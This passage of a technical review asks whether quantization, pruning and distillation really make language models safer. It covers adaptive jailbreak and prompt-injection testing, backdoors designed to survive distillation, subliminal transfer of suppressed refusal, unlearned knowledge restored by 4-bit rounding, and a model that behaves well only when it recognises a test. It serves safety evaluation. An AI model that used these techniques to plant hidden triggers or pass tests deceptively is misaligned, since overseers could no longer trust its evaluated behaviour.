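A tester should start by running attacks prepared on the uncompressed model against the compressed one. This takes little effort, but the results vary. *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (2020) found that attacks on image classifiers transferred poorly between pruned and full networks. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (2023) found no significant difference between pruned networks and their originals, and in *Breaking TinyML* (2026) attacks worked equally well on 8-bit and full-precision networks. For language models, *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that jailbreaks made by tampering with a 16-bit model's weights became much less effective after 4-bit quantization but still worked after 8-bit quantization.

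The test is more informative if it is also run in reverse, by trying attacks prepared on the compressed model against the uncompressed one. If those attacks fail too, the two models probably just have different weaknesses. If they work on both models, while many attacks prepared on the uncompressed model fail on the compressed one, compression may have removed some weaknesses without adding others.

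The tester then optimizes new attacks on each model. Rounding can block the gradients this requires, so Agnihotri and colleagues computed them on a copy that stored the same rounded weights in an ordinary number format, then ran the finished attack on the real 4-bit model.

Attacks that need no gradients help testers check for gradient masking and simulate attackers who can reach a model only through a website. Which of two models looks safer can depend on the kind of attack. *Risk Under Pressure* compares Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. Within ten steps, a gradient attack succeeded on 36% of requests to the original and 67% of requests to the safety-trained version. When another language model rewrote the prompts instead, the attack succeeded on 98% of requests to the original and 75% of requests to the safety-trained version.

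Human testers find attacks that programs miss. In 29 cases that both attempted, Nasr and colleagues' search attack succeeded in 69%, while at least one human participant succeeded in every case. The comparison favours the humans, because many people attempted each case and the program had one run. The best single participant to try all 29 succeeded in 75%.

Differences between human testers can distort a comparison of two models. In the same competition, 9.3% of submissions fooled Gemini 2.5 Flash without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. A filter that only blocks inputs shouldn't make a model easier to fool, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how often they tried. A laboratory can avoid this by explaining the compression method to all its testers and assigning each at random to one version without revealing which.

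The attacker should get the same budget of queries, restarts, working hours and tuning against the compressed model as against the original. Tuning is easy to overlook. Most attack programs come with settings chosen on uncompressed models, so running them unchanged gives the compressed model an advantage. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that using the same test questions and judges for both models doesn't make the attack budgets equal.

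In the invented example below, attacks in a static test succeed 20% of the time on the uncompressed model and 10% of the time on the compressed one. On the uncompressed model, fresh attacks by either kind of program succeed 80% of the time, and those by human testers succeed 90% of the time. Each row is a possible set of results for the compressed model.

| Carried-over attacks | Fresh gradient attack | Fresh search attack | Human testers | Likely meaning |
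|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 80% | 90% | The old attacks no longer fit, and there is no gain |
| 70% | 15% | 80% | 90% | Gradient masking, and no gain |
| 40% | 45% | 45% | 90% | Harder for these programs but not for people |
| 40% | 45% | 50% | 55% | A gain against everything tried |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | A large gain, lost ability or a faulty test |

Gemini 2.5 on the calendar task resembles the first row. Only the fourth row clearly supports the gain, and even there the tester should check whether the compressed model can still do harmless tasks of similar difficulty. Shi and colleagues likewise warn against mistaking a model that follows instructions poorly for a secure one.

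### What a failed attack proves

In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) trained models to behave the same way whether or not a prompt injection was present, using an unaltered copy of each model as the teacher. On AgentDojo, the success rate of static attacks against a Gemma model fell from 39.5% to 1.0%.

Dhouib and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack program that improves by learning from its successes. Against most of the defended models, it never succeeded and so had nothing to learn from. The researchers did not count this as evidence of robustness and limited their claims to static attacks. The same result on a compressed model would be equally weak evidence that the model is robust.

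An attack's failure on the compressed model is stronger evidence of safety if the same attack, with the same budget, succeeds on the uncompressed model, because that shows the attack program can work. The program may still be unable to get a useful signal from the compressed model. The tester can check this by giving the program an easier goal, such as getting the compressed model to reveal a harmless word that its instructions tell it to withhold. If the program fails at that too, the tester should fix it before drawing any conclusion.

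Even when a good attack fails, an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues put it. Repeated failures put an upper limit on the success rate of similar attacks, but not on the success rate of methods nobody has tried.

### Stating the budget and deciding when to stop

The number of steps is a poor measure of how much computation an attack uses, because a single step can include hundreds of queries. Nasr and colleagues report that a common gradient attack takes 500 steps of 512 model queries each, or 256,000 queries, while their own search attack stopped at 800 queries. Agnihotri and colleagues describe their attack more usefully, reporting that 500 steps took three hours on four A100 graphics processors.

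*TRACE* (2026) defines the effort per successful jailbreak as the average effort per request divided by the attack success rate. It then divides the result for a defended model by the result for the undefended one. The same ratio works for compression. Suppose an attacker averages 50 queries per request against the uncompressed model and succeeds on 80% of requests, which is 62.5 queries per success. If the attacker averages 90 queries per request against the compressed model and succeeds on 60%, each success takes 150 queries, or 2.4 times as many.

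Compression complicates this calculation because it also reduces the computing needed per query. *Risk Under Pressure* estimates that one pass through a model takes 2 × the number of weights × the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in arithmetic operations. If the compressed model in the example is a distilled student with half the weights, each query of the same length takes half the arithmetic, and an attacker running it on their own machine needs only 1.2 times as much arithmetic per success as against the original. An attacker who pays a company per query may not save any money. *Fair ASR* criticises arithmetic counts for combining resources that have different practical limits, and notes that outsiders usually can't compute them for closed models. A tester should therefore report queries and computing separately, along with hours of human work and whether the attacker had the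 weights.

Testing can stop once a fair attack does as well on the compressed model as the best attack does on the uncompressed one, because this refutes the gain and further attacks can't change that. Supporting the gain takes longer, because the tester has to use the whole budget for attacks without finding one that does this well. The tester should fix that budget in advance to avoid the temptation to stop while the result looks good.

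A plateau in attack success can mislead testers into stopping too early. Nasr and colleagues' search attack usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. But against Data Sentinel, their learning attacker had almost no success at first, found a few partial successes midway and then improved quickly. A tester who stopped during the early flat stretch would have called the defence robust. Separate runs also varied a lot, so several fresh runs may use the budget better than one long one.

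### Is a higher cost of attack worth anything?

A few defences have done well on this strict test, so it can help a laboratory choose between models. Shi and colleagues' classifier that receives only the user's request let through 3% of fresh attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of nine set-ups for protecting secrets against more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while an ordinary program that checked the model's answers leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

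These successes are weak evidence that a safety gain from compression would survive such an attacker. Both defences work outside the model they protect, whereas an accidental gain is part of the model itself. Checking for a known secret is also much easier than recognising harmful advice. External defences still need more testing too, since *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that defences of this kind have not yet had a systematic, independent adaptive evaluation.

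A defence that fails against an attacker who knows about it can still be useful, because it makes attacks take more effort. *Risk Under Pressure* argues that increasing the resources an attack needs could be as effective as lowering its success rate, since real attackers have limited resources. Nasr and colleagues set a higher bar. They assume an attacker with plenty of computing power and would not call a defence truly secure if a cluster of processors could beat it in a day.

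Some systems have become much harder to jailbreak. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement, reports that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (one that works on many kinds of request) rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, attributes such gains to engineering investment and found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance. Compression alone is therefore unlikely to produce an increase that large.

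How much an increase in attack cost matters depends on whether attackers pay it once or for every request. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated in July 2026 that finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If an accidental gain doubled the $58 and the attacker then used the jailbreak for 1,000 requests, the extra cost would be about 6 cents per request. Doubling the cost matters more if each request needs a new attack, or if the provider watches for repeated attempts and closes the accounts responsible.

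The ratio alone can therefore mislead. Nasr and colleagues' search attack took a median of 14 queries to first succeed against Llama 3.3 70B and 37 against MetaSecAlign, the version trained to resist injections. That is 2.6 times as many, but only 23 more queries.

When no attack succeeds, the tester can still report a minimum cost for a successful one. Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 expert-designed combinations on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They found no universal jailbreak for either model, so they published lower bounds. They left out methods that adapt to the target, so the bounds apply to an attacker who works from known techniques. A laboratory could likewise report an accidental gain as a minimum cost for a specified kind of attacker and level of access.

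### Mistakes that nobody provokes

Many failures involve no attacker. Shi and colleagues use a battery to illustrate the difference between safety and security. Its safety depends on how often it fails by itself, and its security on how easily someone can make it fail from a distance. Stereotyped answers, invented facts and careless advice to ordinary users are mostly safety failures.

A static test is the better tool for errors that arise in normal use, because a large sample of normal requests directly measures how often the model makes them. An adaptive attack would rely on prompts that ordinary users would rarely write. If a compressed model gives fewer stereotyped answers on repeated tests with realistic questions, the gain still has value even if an attacker could draw out a stereotype.

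However, the sample has to resemble real use. Agnihotri and colleagues tested their 4-bit model on 300 prompts from each of two collections. Its success rate fell from 83.3% to 82.3% on carefully written, explicit instructions, and from 66.0% to 57.7% on real users' requests, which were often vague. They ran each test once, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but a laboratory that used only the explicit instructions would have seen almost no damage.

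A higher refusal rate on plainly worded harmful requests helps against people who ask once and give up when the model declines, even if a determined attacker can undo it in an afternoon. A laboratory can claim this benefit from a static test, provided that it doesn't present the result as resistance to attack.

Shi and colleagues note that the model itself can also be the adversary if its goals differ from the user's. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass a static test of any size, so a laboratory that suspects this should treat it as a security problem.

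## Does distillation leave dangerous capabilities and hidden behaviours behind?

Distillation can leave a dangerous capability behind if the teacher's outputs don't show it and the student starts from weights that never contained it, but many students start from weights that did. Backdoors and other hidden traits sometimes pass to the student, depending largely on whether it learns from the teacher's text or its probabilities and on how closely the two models are related.

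### Two students of the same teacher

Unlearning trains a model to lose a capability, such as knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. Most methods hide the capability without removing it. A few steps of further training on the forbidden subject, which researchers call relearning, can usually bring it back, and even quantization can restore some of it.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether distillation makes unlearning last. They trained a language model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean standing in for the dangerous capability. They trained a second model of the same design, the oracle, on only the English text to represent what perfect unlearning would produce.

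They then trained two students to imitate the oracle's probabilities on both English and Korean text. One student started as the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both ended up with nearly the same outputs as the oracle. Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates, and judged each model by the attacker's best result across those rates. The student that started as the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights took about as long as the oracle.

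An arithmetic version gave the same result. There the models were meant to keep addition and subtraction and lose multiplication and division.

The two students had the same teacher, texts and training objective, and they behaved alike afterwards. Only their starting weights differed, so the difference in relearning can't come from the teacher's outputs. The bilingual student must have kept something useful for Korean in its weights while learning not to show it.

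The fresh student learned Korean about as fast as the oracle, an ordinary model, which suggests that the capability really was missing. Defensive distillation made image classifiers look robust by spoiling the gradients that the attack used, and relearning relies on gradients too. But if the student's gradients had been spoiled, it should have learned Korean more slowly than the oracle.

Two models can thus give the same answers but need different amounts of training to become dangerous. A laboratory can't detect this difference by asking the models questions, so it has to train them and measure how quickly they relearn the dangerous capability.

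### When the teacher only hides the capability

In practice there is no oracle to imitate, because building one would require someone to find and remove every relevant document before training. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with teachers that had learned the unwanted skill and then gone through one of three unlearning methods:

- **GradDiff** trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly and the rest well.
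- **MaxEnt** pushes the model's predictions on the unwanted text towards equal probability for every word.
- **RMU** pushes the model's internal activity on the unwanted text in a random direction.

They distilled each of these models into a student of the same size with random starting weights. The students relearned more slowly than their teachers, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data.

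RMU gave the weakest result in arithmetic. Its teacher scored 62% on the skills it was meant to keep and 6.8% on those it was meant to lose, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher. Lee and colleagues suggest that distillation works less well when the teacher separates the two kinds of skill poorly. This fits the proposed mechanism, since a teacher that still does some multiplication gives the student examples of it.

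For the same reason, distillation is unlikely to remove much without an unlearning step. A chatbot may refuse questions about dangerous pathogens but still predict ordinary biology articles well, and a student that learns to match those predictions will learn biology. Distillation produces resistance to relearning as a side effect, but only if someone has deliberately carried out the unlearning first.

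### Partial damage and partial protection

Training a student from random weights costs a great deal, so Lee and colleagues tried a cheaper method called UNDO. They damage a copy of the unlearned model and then repair it by distillation from the undamaged one. The damage follows this formula:

new weight = (1 − *α*) × old weight + *α* × *β* × noise

The setting *α* controls how much of the old weight disappears, and *β* controls the size of the random noise. For example, if a weight is 0.5, the noise is −0.2, *α* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.1, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.188. With both settings at 1, the student starts from entirely random weights.

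More damage gave more resistance to relearning but also required more repair. On the Korean task, resistance rose roughly in line with *α*, and even an *α* of 0.2 helped noticeably. The arithmetic task needed an *α* of at least 0.55. The amount of noise mattered much less, and shrinking the weights alone also worked.

At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation as measured in training steps. Each distillation step also needs a pass through a teacher of the same size, which by the usual rule of thumb adds about a third to the computation, so the real range may be closer to 80–107%. UNDO more clearly reduces labelling, since it needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires someone to check all of it.

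UNDO's results were less impressive in a more realistic test. Lee and colleagues applied it to Google's Gemma 2 2B and measured the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and hacking. They used an *α* of 0.25 and no noise, so every weight kept three quarters of its value. The model resisted relearning better than it did after unlearning alone, across seven kinds of attack. But its score on a broad knowledge test fell by 4.88%, and other unlearning methods offered a similar balance between resistance and ability. The researchers attribute the weaker results to a short repair phase, which used text amounting to 0.015% of the model's original training data. They may be right, but near-complete removal of a capability has so far appeared only on artificial tasks with very small models.

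### Many students do not start from random weights

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that engineers often start the student from weights derived from the teacher because this improves the result. For example, the distilled models that von Rad and colleagues tested began as pieces cut from a larger model. Such students resemble the bilingual student in the Korean experiment, which relearned quickly.

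Pruning also damages a model, so a pruned student may get some of the protection. But methods such as Wanda choose which weights to remove so that the model keeps as much ability as possible, which could also preserve the unwanted capability. Nobody appears to have measured relearning in students made this way.

Other students start from a different model that has already learned from the web. DeepSeek, for example, trained existing Qwen and Llama models on text from its much larger R1. Those students have no weights from the teacher, but they may have learned the dangerous material before distillation began. The Korean experiment avoided this problem because its student started with random weights, which contained no Korean.

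According to a later post about the project, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, robust unlearning requires enough damage to the weights, but that damage doesn't guarantee it. The amount needed probably depends on the model's size, its training time and the capability, so a laboratory still has to test each student by trying to make it relearn the capability.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) disputes that heavy damage is necessary. It describes 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same retraining attack. The attack restored only the knowledge removed after unlearning had reduced the model's general performance by more than 0.1%. If this holds for stronger attacks, careful unlearning might not need distillation. The two projects used different models and attacks, so their results don't settle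 whether heavy damage is necessary.

No one seems to have independently replicated the two-student experiment yet. The closest later work is *DUET* (2026), which distilled a model instructed to withhold knowledge of Harry Potter into a student without those instructions. When an attacker's prompt told the models to ignore earlier instructions, the instructed model's score on Harry Potter questions rose from 4.5 to 37.6, close to its normal 40, while the student's rose only from 6.0 to 7.3. Distillation therefore made the behaviour harder to undo with a prompt, but a prompt is a much weaker attack than retraining.

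### Backdoors in text and in probabilities

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual word. Ordinary tests miss it because the tester doesn't know the trigger. If distillation reliably removed backdoors, a laboratory could clean a suspect model by training a student from it.

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in two teacher models, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 4B. The teachers refused almost every question that contained a trigger and answered other questions normally. Student models of the same size or smaller then learned from them, with no examples of the backdoor in their training data. Some students trained on text the teacher had written, while others learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. The training data was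 either number sequences or answers to general questions.

The table shows how often models refused questions that contained a trigger. The last column covers one student and a type of trigger designed to survive distillation.

| What the student learned from | Average of four students and four triggers | Gemma 4B, trigger designed for distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (model before distillation) | 2.2% | 1.5% |
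| Text, number sequences | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Text, answers to questions | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Probabilities, number sequences | 9.9% | 2.0% |
| Probabilities, answers to questions | 31.0% | 85.5% |

Students that learned from text showed no sign of the backdoor. In students that learned from probabilities, the trigger designed for distillation produced refusals in 85.5% of cases for Gemma 4B, 69.0% for Qwen3-1.7B, 56.5% for Gemma 2B and 19.0% for Qwen3-0.6B. Within each family, the backdoor was weaker in the smaller student. Gemma 4B refused only 4% of questions without the trigger, so an ordinary test would have shown nothing unusual.

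A teacher's probabilities reveal more about a backdoor than its written answers do. Suppose the backdoor raises the teacher's probability of opening an ordinary answer with a refusal from 0.01% to 0.1%. In 3,000 written answers, the expected number of refusals rises from 0.3 to three, which would hardly affect a student trained on them. Training on the probabilities would expose the student to the tenfold increase in every answer.

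Mansurov and colleagues' first measure of refusals would have shown a false safety gain. They had trained the teachers to refuse with one fixed sentence, and they searched the students' answers for it. This search gave a refusal rate of 0.0% for every student, including the one that refused 85.5% of the time, because the students refused in their own words. A judge model detected these refusals, and it matched human labels on 49 of 50 answers.

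In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) studied a more dangerous behaviour, in which the trigger makes a model answer harmful requests. They distilled Llama 2 models containing six existing backdoors into clean Llama 2 models, training each student on its teacher's output probabilities. The teachers gave harmful answers to between 10% and 93% of the triggered requests, while no student exceeded 6%.

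De Muri and colleagues warn against taking comfort from this. The people who designed those backdoors had not considered distillation, and their triggers rarely occur in ordinary training text, so the students had little to learn from. When the team designed a backdoor to survive distillation, students gave harmful answers to as many as about 60% of triggered requests. The backdoor often transferred even when the attacker had guessed wrongly which data the student would train on.

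Some students also became unsafe without the trigger. A Qwen2.5 teacher gave harmful answers to 4.3% of requests without the trigger, but its student gave them to 45.3%, and to 63.3% with the trigger. A Mistral student of a Llama 2 teacher gave harmful answers to about 21% of requests with or without the trigger. Distillation had exposed the hidden fault, so a normal safety test would catch it.

### Why the two backdoor studies differ

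De Muri and colleagues trained their students on probabilities, although Mansurov and colleagues describe this older study as showing that ordinary backdoors fail to pass through the teacher's text. The older result therefore doesn't support the claim that text is safe, and it seems to conflict with the newer finding that probabilities carry backdoors. With triggers not designed for distillation, Mansurov's Gemma 4B students still refused 42–46% of questions after learning from probabilities on general questions.

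Differences between the planted behaviours probably explain much of this conflict. Chat models can already refuse requests, so a small change may be enough for a student to learn a planted refusal, whereas getting a safety-trained student to answer harmful requests means overcoming its training. Most of the older backdoors were also weak in the teachers. Five of the six teachers showed the planted behaviour no more than 37% of the time when triggered, compared with nearly 100% in the newer study.

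The evidence that distilling through text blocks backdoors therefore comes mainly from one study of small models with one planted behaviour, and most of it from single training runs. A laboratory that distils its own model may prefer to use the teacher's probabilities instead of its text, because it has access to them and the student usually learns more from each example that way.

### A safer student with a backdoor

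In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives each word. Developers have begun using it to teach models to refuse harmful requests. Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this use in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, with teachers that generally refused harmful requests but answered them when a trigger was present. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, and added a few prompts containing the trigger to 1,000 clean ones.

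With 30 such prompts, students the same size as their teachers gave harmful answers to about 67% of triggered requests at 3 billion weights and 50% at 7 billion. Without the trigger, both students gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, which was less often than before distillation. A standard safety test would have correctly shown that improvement but missed the backdoor.

Students smaller than their teachers needed more trigger prompts in training to pick up the backdoor. A student with 1.5 billion weights showed almost no backdoor after training with 30 trigger prompts, but gave harmful answers to about 98% of triggered requests after training with 100.

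Longer training also brought out backdoors that had seemed absent. With only ten trigger prompts, a 3-billion-weight student with a teacher of the same size hardly responded to the trigger after eight passes through the data, but after 16 passes it gave harmful answers to 67% of triggered requests. A clean result partway through training is therefore weak evidence that the finished model has no backdoor. Limiting how strongly each word could change the student delayed the backdoor in several settings, but Luo and colleagues regard reliable prevention as an open problem.

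This attack requires someone to corrupt both the teacher and some of the prompts. A laboratory that controls both faces a smaller risk than one that downloads them, though it may not know about every fault in its own teacher.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training a student on a teacher's text is less effective at keeping out traits that are always active. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a teacher with a preference for a certain animal could pass the preference to a student through text that never mentioned animals, such as lists of numbers. They called this subliminal learning. In their experiments, this happened when the teacher and student came from the same base model.

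A toy example shows how a shared start can cause this. Suppose two weights, *a* and *b*, both raise the probability of the number 7, and *b* also makes a model more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. A developer increases *b* by 0.2 in the teacher, which now writes 7 more often. Training the student on only the teacher's numbers raises both of its weights by 0.1, so the student also becomes slightly more likely to name the owl. In an unrelated model, the weights that affect the number 7 may have no effect on whether it names the owl.

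The opposite happened in the Korean experiment, where the student started from random weights and had nothing from which to recover the skill. Shared weights help hidden capabilities survive as well as helping hidden traits pass to the student.

However, a different starting point does not fully block subliminal learning. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) trained students on number sequences generated by teachers with animal preferences, and compared them with control students whose teachers had no such preference. The table shows how often a student's preference was stronger than in every control, and by how many percentage points those students exceeded their matched controls. The models are mostly versions of Pythia, a family of small open models.

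| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

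Each of these rates is far above chance. Unrelated students usually picked up very little, but a few picked up a lot. These students had all learned from large amounts of text before distillation, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a student that started from random weights.

Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity that the student learns to copy, and reports that it occurs only when engineers train a small add-on instead of all the weights. But Tang and colleagues found the effect in Pythia when they trained all the weights.

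The effect also extends to safety. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) suppressed refusal in two teachers by changing their internal activity. They then trained students from the same base models on the teachers' answers to harmless prompts. The table gives each model's attack success rate on 100 harmful requests, leaving out the weakest setting, which barely changed the teachers.

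| Strength of suppression | Llama 2 7B teacher | Its student | Qwen2.5 7B teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

König and colleagues divide the rise in the student by the rise in the teacher. For Qwen at the strongest setting, the ratio is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61, so the student took on about three fifths of the damage. Llama's highest ratio was 0.32, and its student stayed safe until the teacher was badly compromised. The strongest setting made 19% of the Llama teacher's answers incoherent, so Llama's result at that setting is less reliable.

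A laboratory that compared the Qwen student only with its teacher could easily mistake these results for an accidental safety gain, because the student's attack success rate is 32 points lower. But that rate is 54 points higher than that of a student of the unaltered teacher.

The harmless answers may also have differed visibly, for example by containing fewer warnings. If so, some of the transfer was ordinary imitation. That would be easier for a laboratory to detect, but checking the text only for harmful content would still miss it.

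Subliminal traits can pass through text while backdoors do not, and Mansurov and colleagues suggest this is because a constant preference slightly changes many of the teacher's answers, while a backdoor changes few of them without its trigger. They found that test knowledge behaves like a constant trait. Qwen3-0.6B scored 56.3% on school science questions after training on number sequences from a teacher trained on similar questions, but only 47.4% when the numbers came from a teacher that had not been. The student may have learned a better way of answering multiple-choice questions rather than any science, but even that would have come from text with no visible connection to the test.

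Filtering the training text is therefore not enough, and testing the student helps only if the tester knows what to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that existing methods for studying subliminal learning require knowing the trait in advance, while the main danger comes from traits nobody thought to test for.

### Two recipes with opposite effects

Results also vary with the distillation recipe. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary models with versions distilled in two ways. DeepSeek's R1 recipe trains a student model on text from a stronger teacher. IDA, the recipe behind the Cogito models, also corrects the student on its own outputs, according to the paper.

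In the robustness test, models classify short texts, for example as positive or negative, after someone has altered the wording to mislead them. On a scale of 0 to 100, Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.9 before distillation and 2.6 after distillation with the R1 recipe. IDA lowered Llama's score less. Qwen2.5 14B became more robust with IDA but scored only 7.9 with the R1 recipe.

Deniz and colleagues attribute the collapse to the student getting no feedback on its own outputs. They say a student that only copies a teacher's text becomes overconfident, so a small change in wording can reverse its answer. They also compared internal activity on 50 altered texts, using a similarity measure where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The R1 version of Llama scored 0.09 for similarity to the original, and the IDA version scored 0.83.

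The score of 2.6 is suspiciously low, though. The tasks have two or three possible answers, so random guessing would score at least 33. A model that scores far below that has probably stopped giving answers in the format the test expects. R1 models write out their reasoning first, which could have disrupted the scoring and could also explain why their internal activity looked so different. Another R1 model, based on Qwen3 8B, scored 65.6, so the training method doesn't always lead to such a low score.

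Other results suggest that the R1 version of Llama did lose some safety. Its score for responding safely to harmful prompts fell from 96.6 to 73.4, and its resistance to jailbreaks fell from 55.4 to 43.9. These tests don't require a one-word label, so a change in answer format is less likely to explain the losses.

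## Does the gain last when the model is changed again?

The gain often disappears when the model is changed again. In the most direct test so far, a 4-bit version of a small Llama model had a jailbreak compliance rate 10 points lower than the original's, but the gain disappeared when the researcher used a different 4-bit method. Even a property that developers deliberately trained into a model can disappear after a routine change, while quality scores hold steady or improve.

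Teams routinely move a model to a format that is cheaper to run, train it further on a customer's data, adjust how random its answers are or replace it with a newer version. Almost every widely used language model is quantized, according to *the model you audit is not the model you ship* (Ferrara, 2026). Developers usually test the full-precision model, assume the result holds for the compressed one and rarely check.

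### A gain that came from one pattern of rounding

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya tested compressed versions of Llama 3.2 3B on 400 jailbreak prompts. The uncompressed model complied with 45.0% of them, and the default 4-bit version with 34.8%. The table shows the change in compliance for each version. MXFP4 is another 4-bit number format, and Q4_K_M is a GGUF format.

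| Version | Bits per weight | Change in compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Default 8-bit | 8.5 | −1.3 |
| Default 4-bit | 4.5 | −10.3 |
| GPTQ | 4.5 | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −16.0 |
| AWQ | 4.5 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.0 | +2.5 |

The changes for the 8-bit, AWQ and Q4_K_M versions are too small to distinguish from zero, so a team that found the gain in the default 4-bit version would lose it by moving to any of these three. The team might even choose AWQ after checking quality, because that version stayed slightly closer than the default one to the original model's harmless replies. In the Qwen model that Agnihotri and colleagues tested, by contrast, AWQ gave a small gain and another 4-bit method raised compliance with harmful requests by 4.3 points.

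To find out where the gain came from, Kaya added altered versions of each weight's rounding error to the original model. Adding half of each error lowered compliance by 5.8 points. Reversing the sign of every error raised it by 3.7 points, although that rise could be chance. Six sets of shuffled or random errors of the same size changed compliance by −7.3 to +6.5 points, averaging −1.1.

The gain therefore depended on the exact pattern of rounding errors. Rounding to a new format, or training the model further before rounding it again, produces a new pattern, and there is no particular reason for it to shift the model's behavior in the same direction.

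The default 4-bit version hadn't become better at recognising harm either. Its refusal rate on harmless requests written like jailbreaks rose by 5.7 points. When Kaya forced every reply to start with "Sure, here is", the gain shrank to 1.3 points, again indistinguishable from zero.

### Quantization can bring back unlearned knowledge

Quantization can also undo a safety property that developers worked to create. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models to forget either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With the four of their six unlearning methods that also tried to protect the model's other knowledge, the models kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

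The table shows the results of one of the four methods on the novels. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the real text.

| Precision | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.8 | 13.0 |
| 8 bits | 99.0 | 12.4 |
| 4 bits | 85.3 | 75.6 |

The unlearning looked complete until the researchers quantized the model to 4 bits. For comparison, a model trained without the novels scored 14.3 at full precision and 13.6 at 4 bits. The unlearned model's score on related material it was meant to remember also rose, from 33.7 to 51.3, so a team that measured only quality would have seen an improvement.

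GPTQ and AWQ did no better than simple rounding in the news experiment. One method kept the text hidden at 4 bits, but its model had also lost everything it was meant to retain.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to how little unlearning changes the weights. Unlearning has to leave the rest of the model intact, so it moves each weight only slightly. The learning rate controls the size of each training step. Three popular unlearning benchmarks use rates of at most 0.00001, while the developers of Llama 3 8B used a peak rate of 0.0003, 30 times that maximum.

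The rounding step depends on the largest weight in a group and the number of bits, *N*:

step = largest absolute weight / 2^(*N* − 1)

If the largest weight is 0.8, quantization rounds weights to the nearest multiple of 0.1 at 4 bits and of 0.00625 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.437 to 0.431. At 4 bits, both values round to 0.4, which erases the change. At 8 bits, they round to 0.4375 and 0.43125, so the change remains.

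If the weights are spread evenly, a shift of 0.006 moves only about 6% of them across a 4-bit rounding boundary, and each of those changes by 0.1. The other 94% round to the same values they would have had without unlearning. At 8 bits, about 96% round to a different value.

The obvious remedy is to move the weights further, so Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. For the method in the table, the score was then between 16 and 17 both before and after 4-bit quantization. But with another method, the same remedy cut the model's truthfulness score from 35.1 to 0.2 and its factual accuracy from 6.7 to zero.

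A later experiment, posted on a forum as its author's first safety research project, found the same problem in Llama 3.1 8B. The model first learned facts about invented authors, then unlearned some of them by one of three methods. Before unlearning, the model gave the correct answers an average probability of 99.2%, while a model never trained on those authors gave them 10.4%.

| Unlearning method | Before compression | 8 bits | 4 bits | 10% pruned | 20% pruned | 30% pruned |
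|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 2.8% | 3.3% | 67.2% | 18.7% | 97.9% | 93.8% |
| SimNPO | 8.8% | 9.6% | 21.0% | 11.2% | 33.3% | 93.5% |
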